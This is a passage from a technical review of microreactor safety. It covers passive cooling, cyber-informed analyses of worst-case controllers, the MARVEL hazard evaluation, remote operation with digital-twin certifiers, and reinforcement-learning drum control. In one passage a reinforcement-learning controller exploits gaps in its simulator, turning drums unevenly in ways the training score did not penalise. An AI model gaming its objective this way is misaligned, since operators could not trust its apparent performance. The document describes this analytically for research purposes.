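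Huning, Arndt and Christensen, in *An Introduction to Microreactor Licensing Basis Events*, expect that siting a microreactor close to the public would probably offset the advantage of its smaller radioactive inventory. An MIT project studied this problem because it aimed to allow microreactors in dense cities. The team assumed that attackers had seized and deliberately damaged a reactor, then calculated how far away the site boundary would have to be to keep radiation doses within legal limits (Buongiorno, 2022, *Flexible Siting Criteria and Staff Minimization for Micro-Reactors*). This approach does not rely on the controller, the operators or the shutdown system performing correctly.

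### What passive cooling depends on

Fleming and colleagues accept that passive systems are very reliable against faults inside the plant, but they are less confident about events outside it. Natural circulation works because hot fluid is lighter than cold fluid, and the pressure that drives it is small:

Δp = (ρ_cold − ρ_hot) × g × H

Here ρ is the density of the fluid (not reactivity), g is the acceleration due to gravity and H is the height of the loop. For sodium-potassium alloy, a temperature difference of 100 degrees over a height of one metre gives roughly 230 pascals, about 0.2% of atmospheric pressure. With so little pressure, natural circulation is less able than a pump to push coolant past a partial blockage. Fleming and colleagues warn that even a small drop in heat transfer to the surroundings could make the flow break down.

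They give the example of an earthquake that knocks cooling fins off a heat exchanger. Every remaining part may still work, but the analyst has to determine whether the damaged exchanger can remove enough heat, which is difficult to calculate for all the ways an earthquake could damage it. Temperature feedback is less vulnerable, because it is hard to think of an outside event that would remove it. They consider cooling absolutely reliable only if the reactor's power is so low that the leftover heat can always escape to the air.

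The experts they interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Some expected microreactors to run unstaffed except for maintenance, and the experts were divided on whether an emergency would need an immediate human response. Better models could narrow the disagreement. In *Heat pipe cooled microreactor applications using BlueCRAB*, Bajorek and Zaki describe the NRC's early attempts to simulate these reactors. They expect large safety margins, partly because heat pipes work passively, but say the designs are hard to model because they are so new.

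Heat pipes avoid some of the problems of natural circulation because a core has many of them and each works separately. In a simulation in Idaho National Laboratory's *Multiphysics results*, the failure of a single heat pipe at normal power was benign, and the reactor could keep running. Huning and colleagues list the failure of several pipes (as in the drum example) as a separate and generally rarer type of accident.

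### Sandia's worst-case controller

Researchers at Sandia have analysed what would happen if an attacker controlled every digital device in a microreactor. The assumption behind this cybersecurity study is also useful for autonomous control, because such an attacker could issue any command that a software error or a badly trained neural network could produce. A physical feature that defeats the attacker therefore also protects against errors by the controller.

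The method, which Maccarone, James and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Graded Approach for the Design of Secure Instrumentation and Control*, took from draft NRC guidance, has three tiers:

1. Assume that the attacker can give any command the equipment can carry out. If the physical design still prevents the harm, the analysis of that accident stops here.
2. For the remaining accidents, find the ways an attacker could reach the relevant systems, and close them with fixed measures such as separating networks.
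3. Where an attacker could still get in, add active defences to stop the attack from succeeding.

A feature passes the first tier only if it eliminates the harm. A feature that only delays the harm is useful, but the accident still goes on to the second tier.

Maccarone and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical heat-pipe reactor based on public information about eVinci, filling in the site layout and control network with their own judgement. They used the first three steps of STPA to find unsafe control actions and then examined three scenarios for the control drums:

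| Scenario | Expected result | Proposed design feature |
|---|---|---|
| The drums give the reactor too much reactivity | Power rises until the emergency system shuts the reactor down | A limit on motor speed, and physical limits on drum position in each operating mode |
| The drums give it too little | Power falls; repeated cycles could wear out heat pipes and other equipment | Separate motors for adding and removing reactivity |
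| The controller receives false drum positions | Power rises until the emergency system shuts the reactor down | Several position sensors |

The first tier ruled out none of the three. In each case, Maccarone and colleagues concluded that their proposed features would slow the harm but not prevent it. The case for separate motors shows how safety measures can conflict. A slow motor limits how fast a bad command can add reactivity, but it would also be slow to remove reactivity when operators need a shutdown. Using two motors solves this but makes the drum system more complicated.

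These results do not show that a bad drum command would release radioactive material. The researchers did not calculate fuel temperatures, so they did not test whether feedback alone would protect the core. The losses they considered also include lost power generation and lost reputation, which passive safety is not meant to prevent. The paper is inconsistent about which way the drums turn to add reactivity, although the intended scenarios are clear enough. The study does establish that "the reactor is passively safe" is too general a claim to end an analysis of the drums. A developer has to identify the physical feature that stops each accident and show that it does so.

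The main consequence for the control system is its separation from emergency shutdown. In the second tier, Maccarone and colleagues found that their original network gave too little protection, so they divided it into four security levels. They put emergency shutdown and the passive cooling vault in the most protected level and ordinary drum control in the next. The most protected level may not have wireless links or share maintenance computers with other levels, and at most it may send data out. Taken literally, these rules would prevent an off-site monitor from triggering the emergency shutdown system over the network. The monitor would have to use the ordinary drums, which the faulty controller also commands. Maccarone and colleagues left out the third tier because it needs a more detailed design.

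### The MARVEL hazard evaluation

Patterson's evaluation of MARVEL covers a real, nearly complete design and is broader than the single-command STPA by Eggers and colleagues. It contributed to the safety case that the Department of Energy requires for the reactor. The team collected possible starting events from regulatory guides and other reactors' safety documents, then looked part by part for failures specific to MARVEL. They traced each event twice, once with the safety equipment working and once with parts of it failing. They then sorted the outcomes by rough frequency and by consequences for the public and for workers. The frequency bands run from "anticipated", more than once in 100 years, to "beyond extremely unlikely", less than once in a million years.

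The main accidents at power are unwanted increases in reactivity, loss of heat removal, blocked coolant flow and coolant leaks. MARVEL's coolant circulates naturally, so there are no pumps to fail, but debris or bent fuel pins could block the flow. Leaks are a chemical hazard as well as a radioactive one. The reactor holds about 120 kilograms of sodium-potassium alloy, which reacts violently with water and can burn in air, giving off caustic fumes. A second vessel around the reactor would catch most leaks and keep the core covered.

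Drum errors are the accidents closest to a controller's mistake. A single drum in the wrong position is a small event, which the reactor can tolerate without fuel damage even if it fails to shut down. For larger events, the team assumed that a faulty motor turns its drum as fast as it can. Four kinds of protection apply:

| Protection | What Patterson expects of it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
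| Mechanical stops and relays | The stops keep any sudden increase in reactivity within fuel limits; the relays prevent more than one drum from adding reactivity uncontrolled at a time | They limit the error without shutting the reactor down |
| Automatic shutdown | The protection system releases all four drums, and passive return mechanisms turn them to the safe position; any one drum is enough to stop the chain reaction at full power | It needs a trip signal and drums that can move |
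| Temperature feedback | If the drums do not respond, the reactor settles at a new stable state before fuel or coolant boundaries reach their limits | The reactor is stable but not shut down |
| People | Operators turn the drums by manual command to complete the shutdown | Someone has to be available |

The stops are the most important of these for a learned controller. The analysis behind them does not depend on why a drum moved, so the limit applies equally to a broken motor, a cyberattack and a neural network with a bad estimate. Relying on the stops is simpler than trying to foresee every mistake the network could make, but it works only for mistakes that act through the drums, and only if the analysis is correct.

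Patterson calls temperature feedback the "ultimate means of protection" if the reactor overheats or loses cooling and the drums do not respond. The feedback has to lower the power a long way, because MARVEL's passive cooling can remove only decay heat. The fuel provides the largest feedback, which is negative and immediate, but the beryllium reflectors and the coolant add a little reactivity as they warm up later. Patterson calculates that the total stays safely negative.

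A manual shutdown is needed because heat suppresses the chain reaction, so the reactor regains reactivity as it cools. For the same reason, MARVEL's central absorber rod, which falls into the core under gravity, can stop the chain reaction while the core is hot but cannot hold the reactor shut down indefinitely. Temperature feedback could keep an unstaffed reactor of this type safe for a while, but a person or a separate device would eventually have to move the drums.

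A strong enough earthquake would defeat most of these protections. MARVEL has a trip that responds to the first, weaker seismic waves, so that the drums can turn before the damaging waves arrive. But the team also considered an earthquake beyond the design level in which the building and its crane collapse onto the reactor and compress the core. Reactivity then rises so much that the core breaks apart violently, and feedback coefficients calculated for an intact core give little assurance of safety after such a collapse.

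Patterson concludes that MARVEL can be built and operated safely at its planned site, given the safety equipment the evaluation identified. The small core limits the consequences of a release even if fuel fails. The evaluation was qualitative, made simplifying assumptions where the design was unfinished, and predates the 2025 redesign of the heat-extraction system. In *MARVEL Safety Analysis Strategy and Main Results*, Gerstner (2026) recommends the general approach to other developers. Patterson's safety conclusion is harder to apply to other reactors, because MARVEL's site has a control room with operators and a fenced zone that staff clear before the reactor runs.

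### Time to act in an early MIT design

A larger heat-pipe reactor may leave people little time to respond. *Insights in the safety analysis of an early microreactor design* (Antonello, Buongiorno and Zio, 2023) examines a transportable, semi-autonomous MIT design that produces 5 megawatts of heat. The study searches for hazards with the accident model behind STPA, simulates how the accidents would develop, and uses a logic diagram to estimate the risk. This combination suits a new design because it does not require operating experience.

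The analysis found two main weaknesses in the design. The yttrium hydride that slows the neutrons can release its hydrogen if it gets too hot. The heat pipes can also lose their sodium, and an empty pipe cannot carry heat. Temperature feedback would still lower the power, but only after the core had warmed up, and the hydride could reach its temperature limit first.

For the sodium-loss accidents, Antonello and colleagues calculated a "grace time", the period in which operators can still intervene to avoid unacceptable consequences. Buongiorno's report on the same project shows how such a calculation works. The team delayed the reactor's shutdown by 1, 35, 70 or 100 seconds and plotted the probability distribution of the maximum moderator temperature for each delay. If T_max(t) is the maximum moderator temperature after a delay of t seconds and T_limit is the temperature limit, the grace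 time is the longest t for which P(T_max(t) > T_limit) is acceptably small.

The four delays are inputs to the simulation, not measurements of the grace time, but they suggest that the researchers expected tens of seconds to make a difference. If the grace time is near that range, a person monitoring the reactor remotely would have to notice the alarm, understand it and order a shutdown in under two minutes, possibly while watching dozens of other reactors. An automatic trip would then be much safer, with people as a backup for slower accidents.

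### Which controller errors remain

Passive safety protects the reactor when a controller follows demand badly, turns a control drum too far within its stops, or fails to correct a slow drift. It can also protect the reactor when a controller causes a loss of active cooling, if the core is intact and the passive heat path to the surroundings is clear. In these cases the reactor runs at the wrong temperature or trips, and the owner loses output.

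It does not cover the overcooling that Eggers and colleagues traced to engines left running after a shutdown. Patterson's team had already identified this hazard, and their remedy is to stop the engines automatically and have operators restart them slowly. Temperature feedback does not help, because it adds reactivity when the core gets colder.

It also does not cover wear. A controller that keeps raising and lowering the power may stay within every limit on each cycle and still shorten the life of the heat pipes. Patterson lists fatigue cracks from repeated stress among the possible causes of a coolant leak. So wear that at first costs only money could later weaken the barriers and cooling that the passive safety argument depends on. A protection system that trips on temperature or power might not detect this wear, so someone has to count the cycles and inspect the parts.

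A needless shutdown is the clearest case of an error that is safe for the reactor but harmful to its customers. If the controller at an unstaffed site causes one needless shutdown a year, and the operator who has to restart the reactor takes a day to arrive, the reactor is still available 99.7% of the time. Few people on a large grid would notice the outage, but a remote town with no other supply could lose electricity and heating for a day in winter. A diesel generator would prevent most of that harm, but the town would have to keep buying and storing some of the fuel that the reactor was supposed to replace.

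## What can go wrong when the operators are somewhere else?

An operator who needs a day to reach a reactor can still monitor it and send it commands, as long as the data link works and nobody has tampered with the link. At a conventional plant, the cables to the control room run inside a guarded fence. *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* (Ulrich, Oncken and colleagues, 2023) suggests that private networks for reactors at scattered sites would cost too much. The reactors' owners would probably have to use existing networks that they neither control nor fully trust.

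*Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors* (Culler, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) scores the risks of a system that Idaho National Laboratory designed for remote operation. It concludes that, with standard precautions, remote operation does not dramatically increase the risk compared with local operation. This conclusion depends on automatic controls at the site keeping the reactor safe when the link or the remote operator fails, which the study assumes but does not test.

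### Losing the link

Ulrich and colleagues make interrupted communication a basic design assumption, because the reactor keeps running whether or not its operator is in contact. An operator turning the control drums step by step over a satellite link could add slightly too much reactivity and lose the link before correcting the error. To avoid this, Ulrich and colleagues would let remote operators send only high-level commands, such as an order to lower the power, and leave individual drum movements to the on-site control system. An on-site computer can also check a high-level command more easily than a single drum movement, because the command has a clear end state.

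The effect of a delay depends on the command. Stevens, Oncken and colleagues (2023) include this issue in a list of open problems in *Opportunities and Challenges for Remote Microreactor Operations*. They expect that a delay of milliseconds or even seconds would hardly affect ordinary power changes, but say an emergency shutdown command should arrive as quickly as possible. They suggest that a site might need at least three channels, for control, safety and monitoring. They also ask whether remote operators need an emergency shutdown command at all if passive features already prevent a meltdown.

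Culler, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Architecture Design for Remote Operation of Microreactors*, expect the last stretch of the link to be wireless, probably over a satellite or mobile network. Three channels would add little protection if they all used the same mast.

An outage that stops remote operators from monitoring the reactor removes a safeguard if the safety case relies on them to act. The reactor is still protected if nobody has to act to keep it safe. In 2025 NRC staff were still considering whether a safety analysis may rely on remote actions, according to *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, a paper from the NRC and Idaho by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues.

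### Two digital twins and a certifier

Idaho's system is meant to catch messages that arrive but are wrong. It runs one digital twin of the reactor in the remote control room, where it receives the operator's commands directly and the reactor's measurements over the network. A second twin, at the reactor, receives the measurements directly and the commands over the network. Each twin therefore has one input that nobody could have altered on the way.

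Stevens, Oncken and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Framework for the Resilient Remote Monitoring and Operation*, describe the path of a command:

1. The operator checks the reactor's verified state and enters a command.
2. The workstation sends the command to both twins over separate channels.
3. Each twin predicts how the reactor would respond.
4. A program at the reactor, called a certifier, compares the predictions. If they probably came from the same command, it checks whether the predicted state is safe.
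5. If the command passes both checks, the certifier forwards it to the control system. Otherwise it blocks the command and alerts the operator.

Suppose an attacker intercepts an order to lower the power and turns it into an order to raise it. The reactor-site twin predicts rising power while the control-room twin predicts falling power, so the certifier blocks the command. To succeed, the attacker would also have to intercept the control-room twin's prediction and replace it with a believable one.

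Measurements sent back to the control room go through a similar check. Each twin estimates the reactor's full state from a small set of readings. A second certifier, in the control room, compares the two estimates with each other, with all the readings received and with past data. If everything matches, the operator sees the new readings. If the estimates match each other but not the readings, a sensor may be faulty. Any mismatch starts a diagnosis, during which the screen shows the last state that passed the check. An operator could mistake this old state for the current one unless the display makes its age obvious.

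The system also needs the link to accept any remote command, because the certifier at the reactor compares predictions from both ends. An outage therefore blocks even an order to reduce power.

Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who gains access to a genuine operator's workstation poses a further difficulty. Both twins then receive the same command, and the certifier blocks it only if the predicted state is unsafe. The intruder could still cut the town's electricity, or wear out the heat pipes with repeated power changes that are each acceptable.

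### Scoring the risks

Culler and colleagues sorted the risks into five categories. Culler and colleagues' slides for the study list 28 example events, including these:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical system failure | A critical sensor fails; a component breaks; the reactor exceeds a safety limit |
| Remote communications failure | The network provider has an outage; a router fails; messages go missing |
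| Remote communications hacking | An attacker floods the link, alters messages or replays old ones |
| Endpoint failure | A software update goes wrong; an operator makes a mistake; a fire alarm goes off in the control room |
| Endpoint hacking | An attacker takes over a workstation or a digital twin; an insider misuses access |

An endpoint is a computer at either end of the link. The study gives each event two scores:

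| Score | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely ever to happen | Needs attention; no immediate effect on control or safety |
| 2 | Likely at least once in 10 years | Needs rapid attention; delayed effect on control or monitoring |
| 3 | Likely at least once in 5 years | Needs immediate attention; affects remote monitoring and control |
| 4 | Likely at least once in 2 years | Needs immediate attention; may affect how the plant works |
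| 5 | Likely at least once in a year | Needs immediate intervention on site; may cause damage or affect safety |

Risk is likelihood × consequence. The study's charts show the category of each event but not its name, so the scores here are only illustrative. If the network provider is likely to have an outage at least once in two years, the likelihood is 4. The outage interrupts remote monitoring and control, so the consequence is 3 and the risk is 4 × 3 = 12. If a second, independent link made a complete loss of contact likely only once in ten years, the likelihood would fall to 2 and the risk to 2 × 3 = 6.

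Before any precautions, the scores ranged from 2 to 20 out of 25, and many events were towards the upper end of the consequence scale. When an event's likelihood or consequences could vary, Culler and colleagues chose high scores to avoid understating the risk.

Culler and colleagues report no "catastrophic" event, meaning one with both high likelihood and high consequence, but they evidently reserve the word for events that score 5 on both scales, so its absence is limited reassurance. An event with a risk of 20 must score 4 on one scale and 5 on the other. It is either likely every two years and needs immediate intervention on site, or likely every year and may disrupt the plant.

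Culler and colleagues then applied the twelve principles of cyber-informed engineering, the approach Eggers and colleagues used for MARVEL. The precautions include dividing the network into sections, encrypting messages, adding backup sensors and practising for a loss of communication. The scores fell noticeably overall, but Culler and colleagues say the high-risk events need further work.

### What the scores depend on

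The slides describe the scoring as subjective and intended for comparison, though independent experts checked it. The scores can help a designer decide which problems to tackle first, but they do not measure how much safer the design has become. An event with a likelihood of 5 happens about ten times as often as one with a likelihood of 2, but its score is only two and a half times as high. The study also scored only the remote system, so its comparison with local operation is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

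Culler and colleagues' largest assumption is that the worst outcome, a loss of nuclear safety, is already "engineered out" because automatic local controls, such as rods that fall into the core under gravity, would keep the reactor safe. The main remaining consequence of remote operation is losing monitoring or control, which could still leave customers without electricity. This assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the risks of the link, but it means the low scores are not evidence that the local controls are safe, particularly if those controls include a learned controller.

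Culler and colleagues also evaluated each risk independently, but a single event can cause several problems at once. An earthquake could damage the reactor's cooling system, disable a sensor and bring down the mobile network when the operators most need to see what is happening.

Ulrich and colleagues give 100 reactors per control centre as an example of an economical ratio. At that ratio, an event that happens once every two years at each reactor would happen about once a week across all 100. A failure at the control centre could affect all of them at once.

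The paper and the slides give different impressions of how the precautions work. The paper attributes most of the improvement to smaller consequences, because attacks and part failures are hard to prevent. In the slides, six of the seven distinct examples reduce likelihood. They include firewall rules against floods of messages, priority access to the mobile network, and staff vetting. The seventh, a backup for a critical sensor, reduces consequences.

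Some of the difference may come from how the slides label each measure. In one example, a standard protocol resends lost data, and the slides classify this as reducing likelihood. But the data are still lost the first time, so the protocol arguably reduces the consequence of the loss. The distinction matters for design because a firewall helps only if it stops the attack, while a backup sensor can help whether the first one wore out or an attacker disabled it.

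### When both twins are wrong

The twins are deliberately different. The control-room twin represents an average reactor of its type, while the reactor-site twin is fitted to one particular unit and its history. An attacker who takes over one therefore does not learn the details of the other. These differences make the twins harder to hack, but both could still contain the same physics errors.

*Modeling for a Digital Twin-Based Remote Operation System Framework* (Stevens, Oncken and Gutowska, 2024) describes models for an early version of the system, built for a test rig with a single electrically heated heat pipe. Each digital twin has a physics-based part, which predicts the effect of commands, and a data-based part, which checks measurements. The physics-based part uses Sockeye, an Idaho program. In this version, Sockeye treats the heat pipe as a solid rod that conducts heat extremely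 well, and does not directly simulate the boiling and flow inside.

At one point on the heated section, the model gave 538 °C while the rig measured 583 °C. The model also had the temperature falling by about 10 degrees along that section, but the measured temperature rose by about 61. Stevens and colleagues considered the results promising for an unfinished model, and its accuracy may have improved since. Still, if both twins had this error, their temperatures could match and both be about 46 degrees too low.

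The system could catch this error when it checks measurements, because the certifier compares the twins with actual readings. It cannot check a command this way, because the command's effects have not happened yet. If both twins wrongly predict that a command is safe, the certifier approves it.

A simple calculation shows how much a shared error matters. Let p be the probability that one twin mistakes a dangerous command for a safe one, and let β be the fraction of those mistakes that both twins share. The probability that both are wrong is then roughly:

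P(both wrong) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With an illustrative p of 1% and no shared errors, both twins are wrong once in 10,000 dangerous commands. If a tenth of the errors are shared, both are wrong about 11 times in 10,000. Most of those cases come from the shared cause, as in the earlier pump example.

If neither twin's model included the double heat-pipe failure from the drum example, both could predict a comfortable margin when a remote operator asked for more power. The slides' list of events includes an attacker taking over either twin, but not an error common to both. Using a different physics program for each twin would reduce the danger, as would the interlock proposed earlier, which relies on direct temperature readings instead of either model.

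The certifier could also raise false alarms. As a reactor ages, it may behave less like the average unit, so the twins could give different predictions for a genuine command. The certifier might then block a command that the operator needs. Tolerating larger differences would make this less likely, but the certifier might then miss tampering.

### How much control to move off site

Another way to limit the danger is to reduce what a remote operator can do. Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*, propose five classes, each of which includes the powers of the classes below it. They judge how practical each class is from US rules on physical security and cybersecurity:

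| Class | What the remote centre can do | Example | Practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor only | Receive plant data over a one-way link | Already in use |
| 2 | Send commands from a pre-approved list | Set power to 80%, 90% or 100% | Possibly |
| 3 | Control individual equipment that does not affect safety | Start a pump in a non-safety water loop | Possibly |
| 4 | Control equipment that affects safety indirectly | Move the control drums | Probably not |
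| 5 | Control the safety systems themselves | Operate the protection system | Probably not |

In Classes 2 and 3, the reactor must be able to stay safe without any command from the remote centre. In Class 2, the on-site control system also checks that a pre-approved command suits the reactor's current condition before carrying it out, because even an approved command, such as "set power to 100%", can be dangerous in some plant states.

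These classes describe access and security requirements, not the probability of an accident. They also show that a site can still need staff after the operators move elsewhere. Under the security rules that Oncken and colleagues applied, a reactor needs at least ten armed responders on site at all times. At five employees per post, that would be about 50 people, far more than the crews in the cost estimates for microreactors.

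Autonomous control can reintroduce a remote link into a design meant to avoid one. Oncken and colleagues expect the same security rules to apply to an autonomous controller that runs entirely on site, although its complexity would make compliance harder to assess. They would treat a controller that depends on computers elsewhere as a remote operation system. A learned controller that receives frequent model updates from its developer could count as one even if no remote operator ever sends it a command.

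Oncken and Eggers (2026), in *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor*, apply the classes to Idaho's small test reactor. Its designers did not plan for remote operation, and its control network has no outside connections. Because of site restrictions, Oncken and Eggers rule out Class 3 and find that only Class 2 may be possible. The remote centre could be in another town, but it would have to be on the laboratory's network and send commands through an analogue connection. Such a connection can be built to carry only a few fixed signals, which makes it much less useful to an attacker than an ordinary data link. Oncken and Eggers think both classes might have been possible if the designers had considered remote operation from the start.

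### What changes for the operators

Even a secure link with accurate data changes the operator's job. Hughes Green and colleagues examined this after a workshop with the nuclear industry in 2024. They compared a conventional control room with three hypothetical arrangements:

- Operators stay in the control room on site, and an off-site centre only monitors the plant.
- An off-site centre controls the reactor, and a full control room on site can take over.
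- An off-site centre controls the reactor, and the site has at most a few controls, such as an emergency shutdown panel.

Only the last two count as remote operation. The first can come close to it in practice if experts at the monitoring centre start telling the operators on site what to do.

The first concern in the paper is situation awareness, the ability to notice what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. A remote operator cannot hear a rattling pump or walk over to check a gauge. Cameras and extra sensors can replace some of this information, but the operator then depends more on training and on a mental picture of a plant that may be hundreds of miles away. In the third arrangement, there may be nobody nearby to check the plant in person, even though an earlier NRC project concluded that a crew on or near the site was unavoidable.

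Remote operation is harder when one centre runs several sites. Hughes Green and colleagues cite studies of air traffic control and shipping in which people responsible for several locations at once had significant difficulties. A reactor operator might also confuse two units and send a command to the wrong one. Clear differences between the displays for each unit would help prevent this, but the displays for any one reactor should look the same in the remote centre and at the site. If they use different colours or terms, the two crews could understand the plant's condition differently during a handover.

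A review from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which Hughes Green and colleagues also cite, found that shipping companies typically used remote piloting in open water, where conditions change slowly, while skilled local crews did most of the work near the shore. This is discouraging for unstaffed reactors, because the local crews were most useful when conditions were busy and unpredictable.

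Hughes Green and colleagues did not test any of this with reactor operators. They argue that how much it matters for safety depends on what people have to do. If the plant stays safe without human action, the NRC's review of human factors can be narrower. Part 53, the licensing rule for advanced reactors that the agency completed in 2026, distinguishes plants that can handle an accident without operator action from those that can't. A developer who claims that a plant is in the first group therefore has to support the same assumption that Culler and colleagues made about local controls.

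After the rule was complete, two of the paper's researchers returned to the subject in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026). They warn that communication has to support people during cyberattacks and poor connection as well as in normal operation. They also want each team's authority settled in advance, because people who are unsure who is in charge may hesitate or act against each other. If the link is failing, for example, a remote operator might assume that a technician at the site has taken over while the technician is still waiting for instructions.

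## What happens when sensors mislead the controller or the plant enters a state it never learned?

An on-site controller can keep running when the data link fails, but it still depends on its sensors. Suppose a power sensor reads 4% low. A controller set to hold the reactor at 100% power turns the control drums until the sensor reads 100%, which puts the true power at 100 ÷ 0.96, or about 104%. The display looks normal because it shows the sensor's reading, and every part of the control system except the sensor works correctly.

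An extra 4% of power would probably not damage the fuel, but it wears parts faster and uses up some of the margin before a trip. A protection system set to trip at 110% still works as planned if it has its own accurate sensor, but if that sensor has drifted by the same amount, the system trips at a true power of about 115%.

The effect of a faulty sensor depends on how the sensor fails. The cases below are illustrative and assume a simple feedback controller, such as PID, holding the reactor at 100% power.

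| Fault | Example | Effect on the reactor | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter by 2 points around the true value | Power is about right on average, but the drums move more than they need to | The scatter itself |
| Drift | The reading slips to 4% low over some months | Power creeps up to about 104% | A second, accurate sensor |
| Failure | The reading freezes at 99% | Power keeps rising until feedback, a mechanical stop or a trip limits it | A reading that stays still while the drums move |
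| Shared drift | Three sensors slip to 4% low together | Power creeps up to about 104% while all three agree | A different kind of measurement |

Averaging a sensor's readings reduces noise but does not correct drift. If single readings scatter by 2 points, the average of 100 independent readings scatters by only 0.2 points (2/√100). If the sensor has drifted and reads 4% low, the average will also be about 4% low.

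Extra sensors have a similar limit. A controller that uses the middle of three readings can ignore one bad sensor, but not an error shared by all three because they aged in the same heat. A heat balance, which calculates power from the coolant's flow and temperature rise, could expose the error because it uses different instruments. But at an unstaffed site, nobody is there to recalibrate any of these instruments.

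Learned controllers make these faults harder to analyse. A PID controller for power responds to one error signal, so an engineer can work out how a biased sensor will affect it. A neural network combines several inputs, so one faulty sensor can produce a combination that never occurred in training, even when the plant is running normally.

### Following demand with reinforcement learning

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Idaho National Laboratory compared reinforcement learning with PID control in a simulated microreactor (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025, *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They used the Holos-Quad design, a gas-cooled reactor that produces 22 megawatts of heat and has eight control drums. The controllers had to make the reactor's power follow a changing demand.

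The simulator uses point kinetics, which treats the whole core as a single point:

dn/dt = [(ρ − β)/Λ] n + Σ (βᵢ/Λ) Cᵢ

n is the neutron population, ρ is reactivity and Λ is the time between neutron generations. A small fraction β of the neutrons is released late by six groups of decaying nuclei. Cᵢ is the amount of each group and βᵢ is its share of β. Reactivity depends on the drum angles, the core temperatures and the amount of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up over hours. These equations can be solved quickly enough for the millions of steps that training needs, but they cannot represent one side of the core running hotter than the other.

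In the simplest version, a neural network sets one speed for all eight drums every second. Its inputs are the measured power, the previous measured power, the next target and the drum angle. After each step it receives a score:

score = 2 − |p − p*|

where p is the measured power and p* is the target, both as a percentage of full power. A training run ended early if the error passed 5 percentage points. This pushed the network to follow demand at least roughly, but it also meant that the network never practised recovering from a large error.

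Tunkle and colleagues trained the network on a single 200-second pattern of demand, which fell from 100% to 55% and rose to 80%. They tuned the PID controller on the same pattern. They also trained a version in which each drum has its own copy of one shared network. They then tested all three on new patterns, with these average errors in percentage points of full power:

| Test | PID | One network for all drums | One copy per drum |
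|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds with steeper changes | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 200 seconds, falling to 30% power | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 seconds, with xenon effects | 0.0064 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The single network did well at power levels below any in its training. On the long test, its average error was about 40 times that of PID, but it stayed within 1 point throughout, and PID had the largest momentary error. Tunkle and colleagues present these results as evidence that reinforcement learning generalises well. The tests support this for new patterns of demand, but they used the same reactor equations as the training.

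Another version shows how a controller can exploit what a simulator leaves out. It used one network to command each drum separately and turned some drums in opposite directions. Its average error on the first test was only 0.13 points, but it moved the drums about two and a half times as much as the single network did. In a real core, unevenly turned drums would create hot and cold regions, but the point model has no regions, so the training score did not penalise the uneven positions. On the long test, several drums reached the end of their travel and the average error rose to 2.22 points.

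The researchers also disabled one drum during the long test. The version with one copy per drum compensated by moving the other seven further. This result is encouraging, but in a real core the drums nearest the stuck one would probably have to move more than the rest, which the simulation could not show.

To test the effect of bad measurements, Tunkle and colleagues added random noise to the power reading, with a standard deviation of up to 5 points, and repeated the test 50 times at each noise level. As the noise increased, the single network and the version with one copy per drum followed demand more accurately than PID and moved the drums less.

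The comparison probably favors the networks unfairly. PID's derivative term amplifies noise because it responds to the change from one reading to the next, and the researchers tuned it on clean readings. With their derivative gain of 0.3, noise of 2 points would typically produce a command of about 0.85 degrees a second (0.3 × 2 × √2), well above the drum speed limit of 0.5 degrees a second. An engineer would normally filter the readings or reduce the gain, and Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that practical controllers are likely to use filtered data.

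The researchers did not test sensor drift, drift shared by several sensors, a frozen sensor or a wrong drum-angle reading. They call testing with biased power and drum-angle measurements an important next step. The controllers also rely on readings exactly one second apart, which real equipment would not always deliver.

Bias matters more than noise because it does not average to zero. If the power sensor read 4% low, a PID controller would settle with actual power at about 104% of the setpoint. The network's response is harder to predict because it also receives the drum angle, and the bias would change the relationship between drum angle and power reading that it learned in training. Xenon also changes this relationship, which may be why the network had a persistent error on the long test even with perfect sensors.

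### NAMAC and the failing pump

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) includes an explicit check for things going wrong. North Carolina State University led the project, and the system only makes recommendations, which an operator can reject. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, describe how it works:

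1. A diagnosis twin estimates conditions that sensors cannot easily measure, above all the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel.
2. A strategy inventory lists the actions that the equipment can carry out.
3. A prognosis twin forecasts the fuel temperature and reactor power for each action.
4. A strategy assessment scores the forecasts and recommends the best action.
5. A discrepancy checker later compares the forecast with what happened, and calls for a shutdown if they differ too much.

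Both twins are neural networks that Lin and colleagues trained on simulations of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled test reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994. Two pumps pushed sodium through its core. In the simulated accident, one pump loses some or all of its torque, and NAMAC must determine when and how much to speed up the other.

The score covers more than safety, giving equal weight to fuel temperature, reactor power and the healthy pump's torque. For each quantity, a forecast earns 5 points per second in the best range, 1 in an acceptable range and −10 in a bad one. An action that keeps the fuel cool but overworks the pump can therefore score lower than one that lets the fuel warm slightly.

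In one demonstration, a pump began to fail at 10 seconds. The researchers paused the simulator at 20 seconds while NAMAC compared 245 possible actions. It recommended raising the other pump's torque from 637 to 716 newton metres, starting at 68 seconds, and predicted a peak fuel temperature of 609 °C, below the 685 °C limit. At both later checks, its forecasts were within 1% of the simulated results.

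Lin and colleagues then ran 46 loss-of-flow tests, varying how much torque the pump lost and how quickly. On average, 96% of cases met the requirement for predicting the effect of the recommended action. The fuel-temperature error exceeded the checker's 10% limit in three cases, and in all three the pump lost all its torque within 10 seconds.

On average, only 67% of cases met the requirement for predicting the action's score. Some of the misses come from the scoring rules, because a small error in predicted power can move a forecast into a different range. When Lin and colleagues widened the ranges for power, the average error in the power part of the score fell from 1.07 to 0.004.

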